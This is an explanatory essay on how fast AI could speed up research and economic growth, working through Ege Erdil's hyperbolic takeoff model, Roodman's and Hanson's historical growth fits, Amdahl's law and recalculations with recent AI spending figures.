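# Speed limits on AI: how far running, improving and deploying AI could outpace economic growth

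## What is being compared when AI is said to speed things up?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs, so their owners can speed them up in ways that are impossible with people. With more or better chips, the same program can finish sooner, or thousands of copies can work at once. AI systems now write software and help with research, including research on AI itself, so economists and forecasters have begun to ask how fast things could change if machines took over most of that work. Their answers range from a modest rise in economic growth to an economy that doubles in weeks.

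Comparisons often start with people. The forecaster Ege Erdil, whose 2022 essay *Hyperbolic takeoff* estimated that AI improves itself ten to a hundred times faster than human civilisation has grown, used the mathematician Terence Tao as his example. He argued that a billion dollars cannot make Tao's brain run twice as fast, but would greatly speed up any current AI system if spent on computing. This leaves open whether running a model ever faster would speed up everything it works on by the same amount, or whether something else would soon limit progress.

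### Three speeds

Execution speed is how fast one running copy of a model produces its output. For language models, it is usually measured in tokens per second, where a token is a piece of text that is on average somewhat shorter than an English word. The pace of AI research is how quickly new systems improve on old ones. Economic growth is how quickly the world's production of goods and services rises. People switch between these without noticing, but a large gain in one can leave the next almost unchanged.

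Suppose, for illustration, that an AI system spends one day writing the code for an experiment, which then runs on a cluster of chips for six days. If the system writes code ten times faster, the total falls from 7 days to 6.1. Execution speed has increased tenfold, but research is only about 15% faster. The six days on the chips are a bottleneck, a step that limits the speed of the whole process when the other steps get faster. A research task that needed no experiment would go ten times faster.

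Research and economic output can also speed up separately. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* describes a case in which better software makes AI systems far more capable on existing chips, so research could speed up without any new factories. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) finds that if machines can do all the work of producing goods, including more machines, output growth rises dramatically even without advances in technology, while automating research alone has less certain effects. A claim that AI makes things "a hundred times faster" is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies the process and the baseline.

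### Rates, doublings and effective compute

A growth rate is the proportion by which a quantity increases each year. If growth compounds continuously, the doubling time is 0.69 divided by that rate. World output grows at roughly 3% a year. The International Monetary Fund expects 3.1% for 2026 after 3.5% in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so two orders are a factor of a hundred.

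| Growth rate | Compared with today | Doubling time | Size after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | the same | about 23 years | 1.03 times |
| 30% a year | one order of magnitude faster | about 2.3 years | 1.35 times |
| 300% a year | two orders of magnitude faster | about 12 weeks | 20 times |

The last row ends at twenty times rather than four because growth compounds within the year. The middle row is roughly the scenario that Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) assess in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, where they compare it to the Industrial Revolution.

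A higher level of output is different from a higher growth rate. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the light bulb as an example. The light bulb raised productivity growth while it spread, but once everyone had it, output per hour stayed permanently higher and grew no faster than before.

Raw computing power understates how fast AI's inputs are growing, because developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less of it. Effective compute corrects for this by multiplying computing power by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If a laboratory triples its chips and its software comes to need a third of the computation for the same result, effective compute rises ninefold. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that physical computing capacity for AI in the United States slightly more than tripled in both 2024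 and 2025, and they take from earlier research a threefold yearly gain in the efficiency of training software. At these combined rates, effective compute doubles about every 16 weeks.

Growth is exponential when the rate stays fixed. An economy of 100 units that doubles every 23 years reaches 200, 400 and 800 after 23, 46 and 69 years, and it never becomes infinite. In hyperbolic growth, the rate rises with size. In the simplest version, an economy twice as large grows at twice the rate, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 100 years, the next three take 50, 25 and 12.5. The total stays below 200 years no matter how many doublings are added, and the formula reaches infinity at year 200.

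David Roodman, who studied the shape of economic history for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses a more general formula in which the growth rate is proportional to size raised to a power B, the acceleration exponent. Growth is exponential at B = 0, B = 1 is the halving case just described, and at any value above zero, size becomes infinite at a finite date. In the discussion under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, Roodman puts B at about 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BCE, which means that each doubling takes about 68% as long as the last. Nothing real becomes infinite, so a hyperbola can describe growth only until something stops it.

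### The long record

Roodman's series starts at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE (in 1990 dollars), which is four million people times a subsistence income of $400. Most people lived barely above subsistence until 1800, so before then historians can estimate output largely by estimating population. Even the population estimates are shaky. Roodman quotes an admission in one standard source that its figures were occasionally guesses.

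The rough pattern is still clear. The post *Hyperbolic growth* uses estimates by the economic historian Bradford De Long to list how long world output took to double. The first doubling after the year 0 took about 1,000 years and the second about 600. The next two took 200 and 100, ending in 1860. Two doublings of 40 years each followed, then one of 20 and one of 15, ending in 1975. Since then doublings have taken 20 years or more, so the acceleration that ran through most of recorded history has been absent for half a century.

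The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, interprets the same history as a few long periods of steady exponential growth, each much faster than the one before. He first fitted the data with a plain sum of exponentials, which gives doubling times of about 230,000 years for hunting, 860 for farming and 15 for industry, but needs an awkward extra term of 58 years between the last two. His preferred version, which lets neighbouring modes blend gradually or replace each other sharply, needs only three terms, with doubling times of 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years. In this fit, farming replaced hunting quickly, while farming and industry helped each other grow and the transition between them was slow.

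Hanson then asked what a further mode would look like if it sped growth up by as much as earlier transitions had. His preferred fit gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. This estimate rests on only three past transitions, one of which is the step from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human populations. It also depends on a 6.3-year doubling time for industry, equal to growth of about 11% a year, which the world economy has never reached. The plain sum of exponentials fits nearly as well and allows doubling times from two or three weeks to four years. When Hanson refitted both versions on data up to 1900, the plain sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, while his preferred version predicted only 22-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold.

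Researchers dispute whether economic growth has accelerated in distinct phases or along a smooth hyperbola. Hanson's best-fitting hyperbola reached infinity in 2004 and missed the data by 10% on average, against less than 2% for his exponential models, though the exponential models also had more free parameters, which makes a close fit easier. Roodman's version of the hyperbola, which adds random shocks, puts the median date of infinity at 2047, but growth was faster in the nineteenth century than it predicts and has been slower since 1990. Erdil argued for distinct phases in *Phase transitions and AGI*, and a critic there responded with British data showing growth of about 0.6% a year from 1476 to 1781 and about 2% after that. At 0.6% an economy doubles in a little over a century, whereas other farming societies needed more than a thousand years, so Britain was already accelerating long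 before the steam engine. Erdil agreed that this counted against a sharp break and that the picture was less clear than he had thought.

The choice between the two curves matters less for AI than the heated debate suggests. On either reading, growth rates have risen by orders of magnitude before, so 3% a year is not a fixed limit. Neither curve includes a mechanism that would show whether AI can raise growth that much again. Roodman takes seriously the possibility that there will be no more accelerations.

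### What gross domestic product leaves out

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that an economy produces in a year. It is the usual measure of the third speed, but it works badly for AI. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that American spending on AI computing rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025. They find that AI output, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000% a year, doubling about every 12 weeks. By this measure, AI output has already reached the growth rate in the bottom row of the table above, while the economy's total output grows at an ordinary rate.

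Most of that figure comes from the quality adjustment. The price of a token from a model of fixed ability fell by about 97% a year. But models' answers also grew about 2.2 times longer each year, so the effective price fell by 94%, and a dollar bought roughly sixteen times as much as a year before. Statisticians have long made a similar correction, called hedonic adjustment, for computers and cars. *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) explains that this method treats a product as a set of characteristics and compares prices with those characteristics held constant. But official statisticians regard a fall of 20 or 30% a year as extreme. Korinek and McKelvey admit that they do not know how closely test scores track economic value, and if a model with much better scores is only slightly more useful to its buyers, 2,000% is a large exaggeration. The national accounts also show little of this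 growth because most AI output is an intermediate good, which firms buy to make something else and which nets out of the final total.

Hanson observes that economies often contain processes that grow much faster than the whole, so a sector that doubles in weeks inside an economy that doubles in decades is less odd than it sounds. He notes that nearly all of these processes slow down as the size of the surrounding economy limits them. Very rarely, one changes the economy so much that total growth speeds up to match it.

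Even with better measurement, technology could advance rapidly while GDP growth barely changed. Trammell (2026) points out in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that real growth is an average of the growth of each good, weighted by its share of spending. Suppose an economy produces only food, and its output grows at 5% a year. Someone then invents the string quartet, and the supply of performances grows at 1%. People have as much food as before, and music as well. But as food becomes plentiful, they spend a growing share of their money on music, and measured growth falls from 5% towards 1%. Trammell's case depends on a plausible guess about what people will want once old goods are abundant.

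Daniel Kokotajlo raises a different objection in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, which is that faster growth may come years after the capabilities that cause it, since firms must first design products, build factories and displace established rivals. By 1700 European powers controlled the oceans and much of the Americas, but world output was still on its old trend. The example concerns power more than prosperity, and Kokotajlo warns against relying on it heavily, but it does show that a flat growth rate is poor evidence that little has changed. Population is the main alternative to output for measuring growth over long-run history, but Hanson prefers output because wealth has grown faster than population over the last century or so.

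### Ceilings on pace

Hanson allows that the economy may be approaching fundamental limits to "growth rates or levels", which are easy to confuse. A speed limit applies to growth rates. It restricts how fast something can change, but not how far it can eventually go. For example, an economy that doubles ten times grows about a thousandfold. With continuous compounding, this would take 23 years if growth were capped at 30% a year, and a little over two years if it were capped at 300%.

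The same holds for AI research. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord considers how long each round of improvement takes, from one system to the better one it helps build. He argues that faster-than-exponential progress would probably end once that time can shrink no further. Later rounds could still produce more capable systems, but the rounds would no longer get shorter.

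## How was AI's growth estimated at up to a hundred times humanity's?

Erdil applied the hyperbolic growth equation described above, with its acceleration exponent B, to the history of the world economy and to the AI industry of 2021, and compared the timescales of growth in the two.

### The model

*Hyperbolic takeoff* measures everything as a share of current world output, including the resources that go into improving AI (f) and what AI systems can produce (x). On Erdil's figures for 2021, f was about 0.001 and x about 0.0005, so the world earned back each year about half of what it spent on improving AI.

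While people do the research, AI output grows as

dx/dt = r·f^(1+B)

Here dx/dt is the yearly increase in AI output, and r is a constant that sets how fast the process runs. With B at 0.5, doubling investment multiplies this yearly increase by about 2.8. AI's own output does not appear on the right-hand side, so if investment stays level, AI output rises by the same amount every year.

Erdil left it out because the AI tools of 2022 mostly helped researchers rather than replacing them. He also argued that any chip scarcity was mostly due to the human work needed along the supply chain. A commenter doubted this because labour makes up only 20 to 30% of the cost of a modern chip factory. Erdil replied that labour can be a bottleneck even if its share of cost is low. In the production function economists use most often, labour's share of cost stays the same however scarce workers become relative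 to machines.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which Erdil means AI that can substitute for human effort, changes the equation to

dx/dt = r·(x + f)^(1+B)

AI output now counts as an input alongside human investment. Once x is much larger than f, the equation simplifies to dx/dt = r·x^(1+B), which is hyperbolic growth. Using the same r and B as in the first equation is a strong assumption, since it means a dollar's worth of AI output advances AI as much as a dollar spent on human-led research did before.

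Dividing both sides by x shows that AI output grows at a yearly rate of r·x^B. The rate constant r is therefore the yearly growth rate when x equals 1, meaning that AI produces as much as the whole world economy does today.

To solve the equation, it helps to follow x^(−B) instead of x. This quantity falls by B·r every year, at a steady pace, so

x(t) = (x(0)^(−B) − B·r·t)^(−1/B)

Output becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero. Erdil calls that moment the singularity, and it arrives after

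x(0)^(−B) / (B·r)

years. Doubling r halves the wait. A larger starting size also shortens it, though by less: with B at 0.5, AI output has to start four times larger to halve the time.

### An exponent from human history

Erdil took B from human history rather than estimating it from AI data, on the grounds that B has no units. If all of history had run a thousand times faster, r would be a thousand times larger and B would be the same, so two systems with very different speeds could share an exponent. AI could therefore have the same B as humanity, but this argument is no evidence that it does.

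A quick calculation in the essay shows why B cannot be very large. If world output grew at 0.1% a year around 1 CE, the formula puts the singularity 1,000/B years later. That would be around the year 1000 if B were 1, and around 2000 if B were 0.5. The later date is at least roughly consistent with the singularity not having happened yet.

The careful estimate comes from Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, which fitted an equation in which growth has three parts. The main part is s·y^B, where y is world output in billions of 1990 dollars and s is a constant. The other two are a very small rate of decay and random shocks, which represent events such as plagues and financial crises. Because of the shocks, the fitted model produces a range of possible histories, and most of the real observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles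 of that range.

His preferred estimate of the exponent B, 0.55, rests on 35 observations and has a standard error of 0.05. Starting the series a million years ago, or using yearly data after 1950, gives values between 0.43 and 0.63. Because the ancient figures are the least reliable, he also tested the effect of changing them, with smaller changes for later dates. Cutting the oldest figures to about 37% of their value gave a B of 0.49, and raising them to 2.7 times their value gave 0.62. An exponent near 0.5 is therefore a fair summary of the record, as long as a single smooth curve is the right way to describe it.

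Standard economics offers a reason why growth would speed up with size. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) gives a worked example. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it invests enough to double all four. Doubling the workers, machines and skills would double output on its own, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. Investment also quadruples, so in the next generation each input grows by four units instead of one, from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold to 36. Technology causes the acceleration, because everyone can use the same idea at once.

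The example works only if output feeds back into every input. In the modern economy one of those links has weakened, because people used to have more children as their incomes rose and now have fewer. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, by a colleague of his at Open Philanthropy, explains that in the most plausible growth models new ideas get harder to find, so even steady exponential growth needs an exponentially growing population. These models are consistent with the lack of acceleration since 1880, but they still allow growth to accelerate if more output leads to more people. Erdil's second equation contains the same loop, with AI systems in place of people.

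In an online discussion of Roodman's work, a commenter argued that models of early growth usually stop fitting eventually, and that adding randomness to this one was a useful technical fix but gave no new insight into the future. Roodman's own tests partly support this criticism. When he fitted the model only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 fell at the 95th percentile of the model's projections. His preferred fit also fails a test of whether its errors are independent, because they come in long runs of the same sign.

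To compare people with AI, Erdil had to convert Roodman's s into his own units. The formula is r = s·Y^B, where Y is today's world output in Roodman's dollars and r is the growth rate at that output. With output of $73.6 trillion in 2019, Roodman's fit to the longest series gives r of about 0.05 a year, the figure Erdil used, and the preferred fit gives 0.07. These fits imply that the world economy should now be growing at 5 to 7% a year. It grows at about 3%, so even the human side of the comparison is uncertain by a factor of two.

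### Working the numbers

For AI, Erdil solved the first equation for r, which equals the yearly increase in AI output divided by f^(1+B). He used revenue as the measure of AI output. The research firm Gartner had estimated AI software revenue at $51 billion in 2021 and forecast $62 billion for 2022, which he rounded to $50 billion and $60 billion. For investment he used $100 billion, somewhat above the published totals he found of $75 billion to $78 billion. World output was near $100 trillion.

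Revenue rose by 0.0001 of world output, and investment was 0.001 of world output. Dividing 0.0001 by 0.001^1.5 (0.0000316) gives an r of about 3.2 a year, about 63 times the 0.05 for human civilisation. Erdil rounded this up to two orders of magnitude in the essay and later described it as one to two.

Roodman then asked what would happen if AGI arrived at once and all of world output went into improving it, so that x(0) = 1. With r rounded to 3, the time to the singularity is 1/(0.5 × 3) years, or 8 months. The first doubling of world output takes about 70 days. Each later doubling takes 71% as long as the one before, so the second takes 50 days and the third 36. After ten doublings, when output has risen a thousandfold, about a week remains before the formula reaches infinity. Roodman points out that in equations of this kind every innovation spreads around the world instantly, whereas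 real innovations take time to adopt, and that any such lag rules out infinity but still allows very large growth.

Erdil himself called the assumption x(0) = 1 "fishy". If the world tried to spend everything on AI, the prices of chips, power and skilled labour would jump, and the money would buy far less than current prices suggest. He thought AI could usefully absorb at most about 10 to 20% of world output. At those shares, an AGI that arrived immediately would take between 18 months and a little over two years to reach the singularity. The 8-month figure would apply only after world output had doubled two or three more times, which he placed between 2060 and 2080.

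### Erdil's ranges and forecasts

To express his uncertainty, Erdil gave each quantity a probability distribution and sampled from them. His median for r was 3, with roughly two-thirds of the probability between 1 and 9, and B was centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The resulting time from AGI to the singularity had a median of three months, with a 25th percentile of one month and a 75th percentile of one year.

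The three-month median depends heavily on when AGI arrives, because in this model a later arrival means a larger economy and therefore a faster takeoff. Erdil's median estimate was that the world economy would be about 90 times its current size when AGI arrives, which would take 150 years at 3% growth. If AGI arrived in an economy of today's size, with his other medians unchanged, the same formula would give about two and a half years. When he replaced his own distribution with one matching the expectations of forecasters on Metaculus, the prediction site that ran the essay contest, the percentiles rose to four months, one year and three years.

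All of these figures assume that AI goes overnight from helping researchers to replacing them. *Hyperbolic takeoff* also has a version with a gradual transition:

dx/dt = r·(f + x)^(ρ(1+B))·f^((1−ρ)(1+B))

The new parameter ρ (rho) measures how far AI can substitute for people. When ρ is 0, the formula becomes the first equation, and when ρ is 1, it becomes the second. In between, progress needs both human and AI effort, so growth in AI output alone brings diminishing returns until ρ passes 1/(1+B), which is two-thirds when B is 0.5. Above that value, growth becomes hyperbolic. Erdil had too little data to say how ρ would rise over time, so he tried a range of paths. In a typical path, the world economy grew by 30 to 70% in the year before the singularity, which would give a year or two of warning.

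Erdil based his final forecasts on these simulations. He gave a 95% chance that AGI would have a large effect on economic growth years before any singularity, and a 75% chance that world output would double within eight years before it first doubles within two. He gave a 50% chance that it would double in four years before it first doubles in one, a test of slow against fast takeoff proposed by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Erdil called the essay only a first word on the subject, and he and Besiroglu later reviewed the wider case for and against explosive growth.

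### Where the factor comes from

The formula for r splits into two pieces. One is new revenue as a share of investment, and the other is f^(−B), a correction for the size of the AI industry. With Erdil's numbers, this gives

r = 0.10 × (0.001)^(−0.5) = 0.10 × 32 = 3.2

Erdil observed only the first piece. A hundred billion dollars of investment came with ten billion of new yearly revenue, a ratio of 10%, which is about three times the growth rate of the world economy. The remaining factor of 32 comes entirely from assuming that the exponent from human history also applies to AI. Three times 32 is about a hundred, which gives the upper end of the estimate when the baseline is actual world growth of 3%.

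Economic history helps illustrate the factor of 32. AI investment in 2021 was a thousandth of world output. In Roodman's data, the whole world economy was a thousandth of its present size about two thousand years ago, with output of $70 billion in 200 BCE and $78 billion in 1 CE. His fit gives growth of around 0.15% a year for an economy that small. Erdil in effect compared a 10% return on AI investment with the world's growth rate in Roman times, a ratio of about 65.

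Whether that comparison is fair depends on why small economies grew slowly. The ancient world had few people to think of new ideas and poor means of sharing them. The AI industry of 2021 was small in money terms, but it drew on modern universities, chip factories and the internet, most of which it had not paid for. If its growth rate depended more on the surrounding economy than on its own size, AI would not speed up as the formula predicts when it grows, and most of the factor of 32 would disappear.

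The choice of historical fit matters less than one might expect. The table shows both sides of the comparison recalculated with each of Roodman's four estimates of B.

| Data behind the fit | B | r for humanity | r for AI in 2021 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 1,000,000 BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 3.6 | 72 |
| From 1,000,000 BCE, each decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 7.8 | 92 |
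| From 10,000 BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 1.9 | 44 |
| From 10,000 BCE, each decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 0.07 | 4.5 | 63 |

A higher exponent raises r for AI, but the fits with a higher exponent also have a higher r for humanity, so the ratio stays within about a factor of two. Dropping the shared exponent would change the ratio far more. If AI's progress were proportional to investment, B would be 0 and r would be 0.10.

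Errors in the investment figure have a larger effect than errors in revenue. If the true increase in revenue was half of what Erdil assumed, r halves. But r is inversely proportional to investment raised to the power 1.5, so if he overstated investment tenfold, he understated r by a factor of about 32. In that case r would be 100 a year instead of 3.2, about two thousand times the human figure, and the time to the singularity would fall from 8 months to a week.

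### Gwern's objection

The writer Gwern criticized this part of the data. Erdil had estimated the cost of creating GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, as a check on his totals. He used AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra's rule of thumb that developing a large model costs 10 to 100 times as much as its final training run, which gave $100 million to $1 billion. Forecast revenue was about $200 million a year, so he concluded that AI models earned somewhat less than their developers spent on them.

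Gwern replied that OpenAI did not have a billion dollars to spend on GPT-3, and recalled its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying the total was something like $20 million. Gwern thought Cotra's multiplier suited an older style of research, in which laboratories repeated full-scale runs. OpenAI had instead trained many tiny models to predict how a large one would perform, then trained the large one once. Gwern estimated that the final run used perhaps 90% of all the computing, and considered a multiplier of two or three more sensible. If so, Erdil had overestimated the cost of many models by a factor of up to a hundred, and their revenue was well above their cost.

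Erdil accepted that Gwern was probably better informed, but thought $20 million was too low once researchers' time was included. At $200 an hour, that would pay a team of 100 people for only about 120 working days each. His main reply was that the model works better with total investment in a field than with the cost of one system, because every developer benefits from what the others discover. He had therefore deliberately chosen broad figures for both revenue and investment, and he admitted that they did not represent the research frontier well.

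Gwern's correction does not directly change the $100 billion figure, because Erdil did not use the GPT-3 estimate to calculate r. But it does raise the problem of what to count as AI investment. Suppose the AI industry consisted of two identical halves. Each half would have the same ratio of new revenue to investment as the whole but only half the investment, so the formula would give each an r about 41% higher. A narrower definition of AI therefore gives a faster estimate even when the underlying business is the same. Erdil's appeal to shared discoveries is a good reason to prefer the total, but it leaves the boundary of the field undefined. AI research also benefits from advances in chip design and software that no count of AI investment would include.

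### The same sum with newer figures

Repeating the calculation with more recent spending figures gives only an illustration, because their categories don't exactly match those in Erdil's data. Gartner (2026) estimates that spending on AI software was $283 billion in 2025 and forecasts $453 billion for 2026, an increase of $170 billion.

Investment could be measured by Gartner's total for AI infrastructure, which was $976 billion in 2025, or by spending on data-centre systems, which was $506 billion that year (Gartner, 2026). The second figure is smaller even though it covers all data centres, not only those that run AI, so the first must include much more than data-centre equipment. The table keeps world output at $100 trillion and B at 0.5. A world economy a fifth larger would raise r by only 10%.

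| Investment counted | Amount | New revenue as share of investment | Size correction | r | Ratio to 0.05 | Time to singularity if x(0) = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil's total, 2021 | $100 billion | 10% | 32 | 3.2 | 63 | 8 months |
| AI infrastructure, 2025 | $976 billion | 17% | 10 | 1.8 | 35 | 14 months |
| Data-centre systems, 2025 | $506 billion | 34% | 14 | 4.7 | 95 | 5 months |

The two new values of r fall on either side of Erdil's, although AI investment is five to ten times larger than the figure he used. The return on investment has risen and the size correction has shrunk, and these changes roughly cancel, as they should if the exponent is about right. Solving for the B that would keep r constant between 2021 and 2025 gives 0.24 with the infrastructure figure and 0.75 with the data-centre one, a range that includes 0.5. This support is weak because it rests on only two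 points in time, and because Erdil's $100 billion was a rounded figure for AI investment in general, whereas the new figures are for equipment.

Both new figures also overstate investment as the model defines it, because much of this equipment serves customers rather than helping to improve AI. If half of the $976 billion went to improving AI, r would be 5.0. Using a narrower measure of revenue can instead lower r. Gartner's category of AI models, which excludes the software built on them, grows from $15 billion to $33 billion. With the infrastructure figure, that gives an r of about 0.18, less than four times the human value.

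Narrowing the definition to a single company can produce an extreme estimate. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had operating expenses of $12.65 billion in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* reports that its revenue was about $4.6 billion that year and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. If the second half of 2026 only matches the first, yearly revenue will have risen by $28 billion, more than twice the operating expenses of 2025. The formula then gives an r of about 200 and a singularity less than four days after AGI. But Anthropic buys chips that other firms designed and builds on decades of published research, and some of its new revenue may have come at the expense of competitors. Its growth is therefore weak evidence of how fast AI as a whole improves in response to investment.

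## Does a factor of ten to a hundred show that there are obstacles?

A reader commenting on *Hyperbolic takeoff* asked why Amdahl's law did not refute Erdil's claim that an AGI could grow by acquiring new processors. Amdahl's law is a formula from computer engineering that gives how much faster a job gets when only part of it speeds up. The reader granted that machine learning is nearly the best case for adding processors, because it consists mostly of predictable matrix multiplications, but doubted that it could scale as far as Erdil needed.

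Erdil accepted the law and said he had not meant that adding processors speeds up a program without limit. He noted that his rate constant for AI was only 10 to 100 times the one for human civilisation. To him, this suggested that obstacles to running models arbitrarily fast appear at timescales not too far from those at which humanity grows. He added that researchers can redesign AI systems to make better use of many processors, and have done so before.

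### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl presented his argument in 1967. If a share p of a job's running time becomes s times faster and the rest stays as it was, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a 100-hour job includes 5 hours of work that can't be sped up. Doing the other 95 hours of work ten times faster cuts the total to 14.5 hours, which makes the job about 7 times faster. Doing it a thousand times faster cuts the total to 5.1 hours, which makes the job 19.6 times faster. Further speedups can't bring the total below 5 hours, so the job can never be more than 20 times faster.

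| Share of the job at a fixed speed | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Rest 1,000 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 17 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 91 | 500 | 1,000 |

Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same size. People with more processors usually take on bigger jobs, and in 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson calculated the gain for jobs that grow with the number of processors. If the fixed part takes 5% of the time on a machine with 100 processors, the machine does about 95 times as much work as a single processor could in the same time. An AI company can also use new processors to run more copies of a model, each at the old speed. Amdahl's law doesn't rule this out, because it applies to a single program.

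The law matters again when the copies have to work on one problem. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert applies it to AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. One researcher gains a lot from directing three or four agents, and some people can make use of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 tasks a day. The agents are also so similar that extra ones tend to repeat each other's solutions. Lambert expects the final bottleneck to be the intuition of the best few researchers and the time experiments take. He offers this as a practitioner's judgement, without measurements.

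Erdil's example of a redesign was the change from recurrent networks to transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots. A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time, and each step needs the result of the step before. During training, a transformer processes all the tokens at once. For a text of 1,000 tokens, that replaces a chain of 1,000 steps with roughly one step per layer of the model, perhaps a hundred in all. Amdahl's law still holds for each design, but the fixed share can fall from one design to the next. If it falls from 5% to 1%, the maximum speedup rises from 20-fold to 100-fold.

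### The argument in steps

Erdil drew his inference about obstacles in two sentences and did not spell out the reasoning. It seems to need these premises:

1. The rate constant for AI is ten to a hundred times the one for human civilisation.
2. Both constants measure the same thing in the same units, so their ratio shows how much faster AI improves.
3. The constant for AI depends mainly on how fast AI systems can run.
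4. If nothing limited how fast AI systems can run, the ratio would be far larger.

It would follow that something does limit the speed of AI systems, at timescales within a factor of ten to a hundred of humanity's.

The arithmetic behind the factor of ten to a hundred holds up reasonably well, but the rest of the argument is much less secure. With recent spending figures and broad definitions of AI, the factor is still between about 35 and 95, though narrower definitions can push it far outside that range.

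### Human researchers and the rate constant

Erdil calculated the constant from the AI industry of 2021, when people did almost all of the research. *Hyperbolic takeoff* itself names human effort and time as the main bottleneck in AI development at the time. If that was right, the constant mostly reflects how quickly people have ideas, write code and build companies. It would then be unsurprising that the constant is fairly close to humanity's own rate, and AGI, as Erdil defines it, would remove that bottleneck.

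Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give some support to this reading in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They argue that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers as today, or if today's researchers worked a tenth as fast. They also estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers and cost about as much to run as today's systems, one leading developer's computing power could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that such companies employ now.

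However, a thousandfold increase in researchers can't simply be put into Erdil's formula, because the formula's input is total investment. With B at 0.5, a thousand times more input would multiply the yearly increase in AI output by about 32,000, but the chips and experiments that researchers need would not increase in step with the number of researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the related point that present AI systems tend to raise research output by less than they speed up human tasks, because labour is only a fraction of what research requires.

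Automation has now gone far enough to allow a rough check. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's own figures, in which AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. By the same figures, AI did 1% of Anthropic's research and development largely on its own in March 2026 and 26% in August, under only broad human supervision. If human pace had been holding the constant down, the constant should begin to rise. The updated estimates of 1.8 and 4.7 a year are below and above Erdil's 3.2 and show no clear rise. This is only weak evidence that human pace wasn't the limit, because most of the automation is only months old and better research takes time to turn into products and sales.

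### Revenue and execution speed

Revenue, Erdil's measure of AI output, is price times the quantity sold. Suppose a company makes its model ten times faster and its answers ten times cheaper to produce, and competition forces it to pass the saving on to customers. If customers ask ten times as many questions, revenue stays the same, so the rate constant does not reflect the tenfold gain in execution speed. Prices have fallen this steeply in practice. Korinek and McKelvey estimated a decline of about 97% a year for a model of fixed ability.

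Revenue can also rise without models getting faster, for example because more firms adopt them or because investors pay for more data centres and a larger sales force. The increase from $50 billion to $60 billion that Erdil used could have occurred whether models ran at a constant speed or doubled in speed every month. So we can learn something from the constant about how fast the AI business grew for each dollar invested, but very little about how fast a model can run.

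### Two constants, measured differently

For AI, Erdil compared growth with the resources that went into improving AI, but for humanity he used the growth of the whole economy, including everything that people ate, wore or burned for heat. Measuring both the same way changes the answer considerably.

Suppose, in round numbers, that the world invests a quarter of its output. Growth of 0.05 a year then comes from an input of 0.25 instead of 1, and humanity's constant becomes

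0.05 / 0.25^1.5 = 0.4

AI's 3.2 is only eight times as large. If only research counts as investment, at perhaps 2% of output, humanity's constant rises to about 18 and AI becomes the slower of the two. Research alone is probably too narrow, since people also improve an economy by building roads and training workers. But AI investment in Erdil's sense also lies between research and general spending, so it is hard to say which comparison is right.

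The ratio also assumes that the exponent B is the same for humanity and AI, but Erdil wrote only that it "might be" the same for different intelligent systems. The unit of measurement cancels out of the ratio only if the two exponents are the same. Suppose B is 0.5 for humanity and 0.25 for AI. If the unit is today's world output, Erdil's revenue and investment figures give AI a constant of 0.56, which is 11 times humanity's. If the unit is a thousandth of today's world output, the same figures make AI's constant 63 times humanity's.

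### What a low constant would mean

Even a perfect measurement would not show where the obstacle lies. Erdil's figures give a ratio of about 63. If that were the speed-up of a whole process, Amdahl's formula would allow at least two explanations. Every step could be running 63 times faster, or AI could be doing 98.4% of the work instantly while the other 1.6% still went at the old pace. Erdil wrote of obstacles to making models run arbitrarily fast, but in the second case the models would already be running at infinite speed and the whole delay would come from the 1.6%.

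A low constant also doesn't cap growth in Erdil's model. With his values, AI output grows by 320% a year when AI produces as much as today's world economy and by 3,200% a year when it produces a hundred times as much. A constant a hundred times smaller would only delay these rates. With a true speed limit, growth would at some point stop accelerating as AI output increased, but we can't tell from a single value of r whether this would happen.

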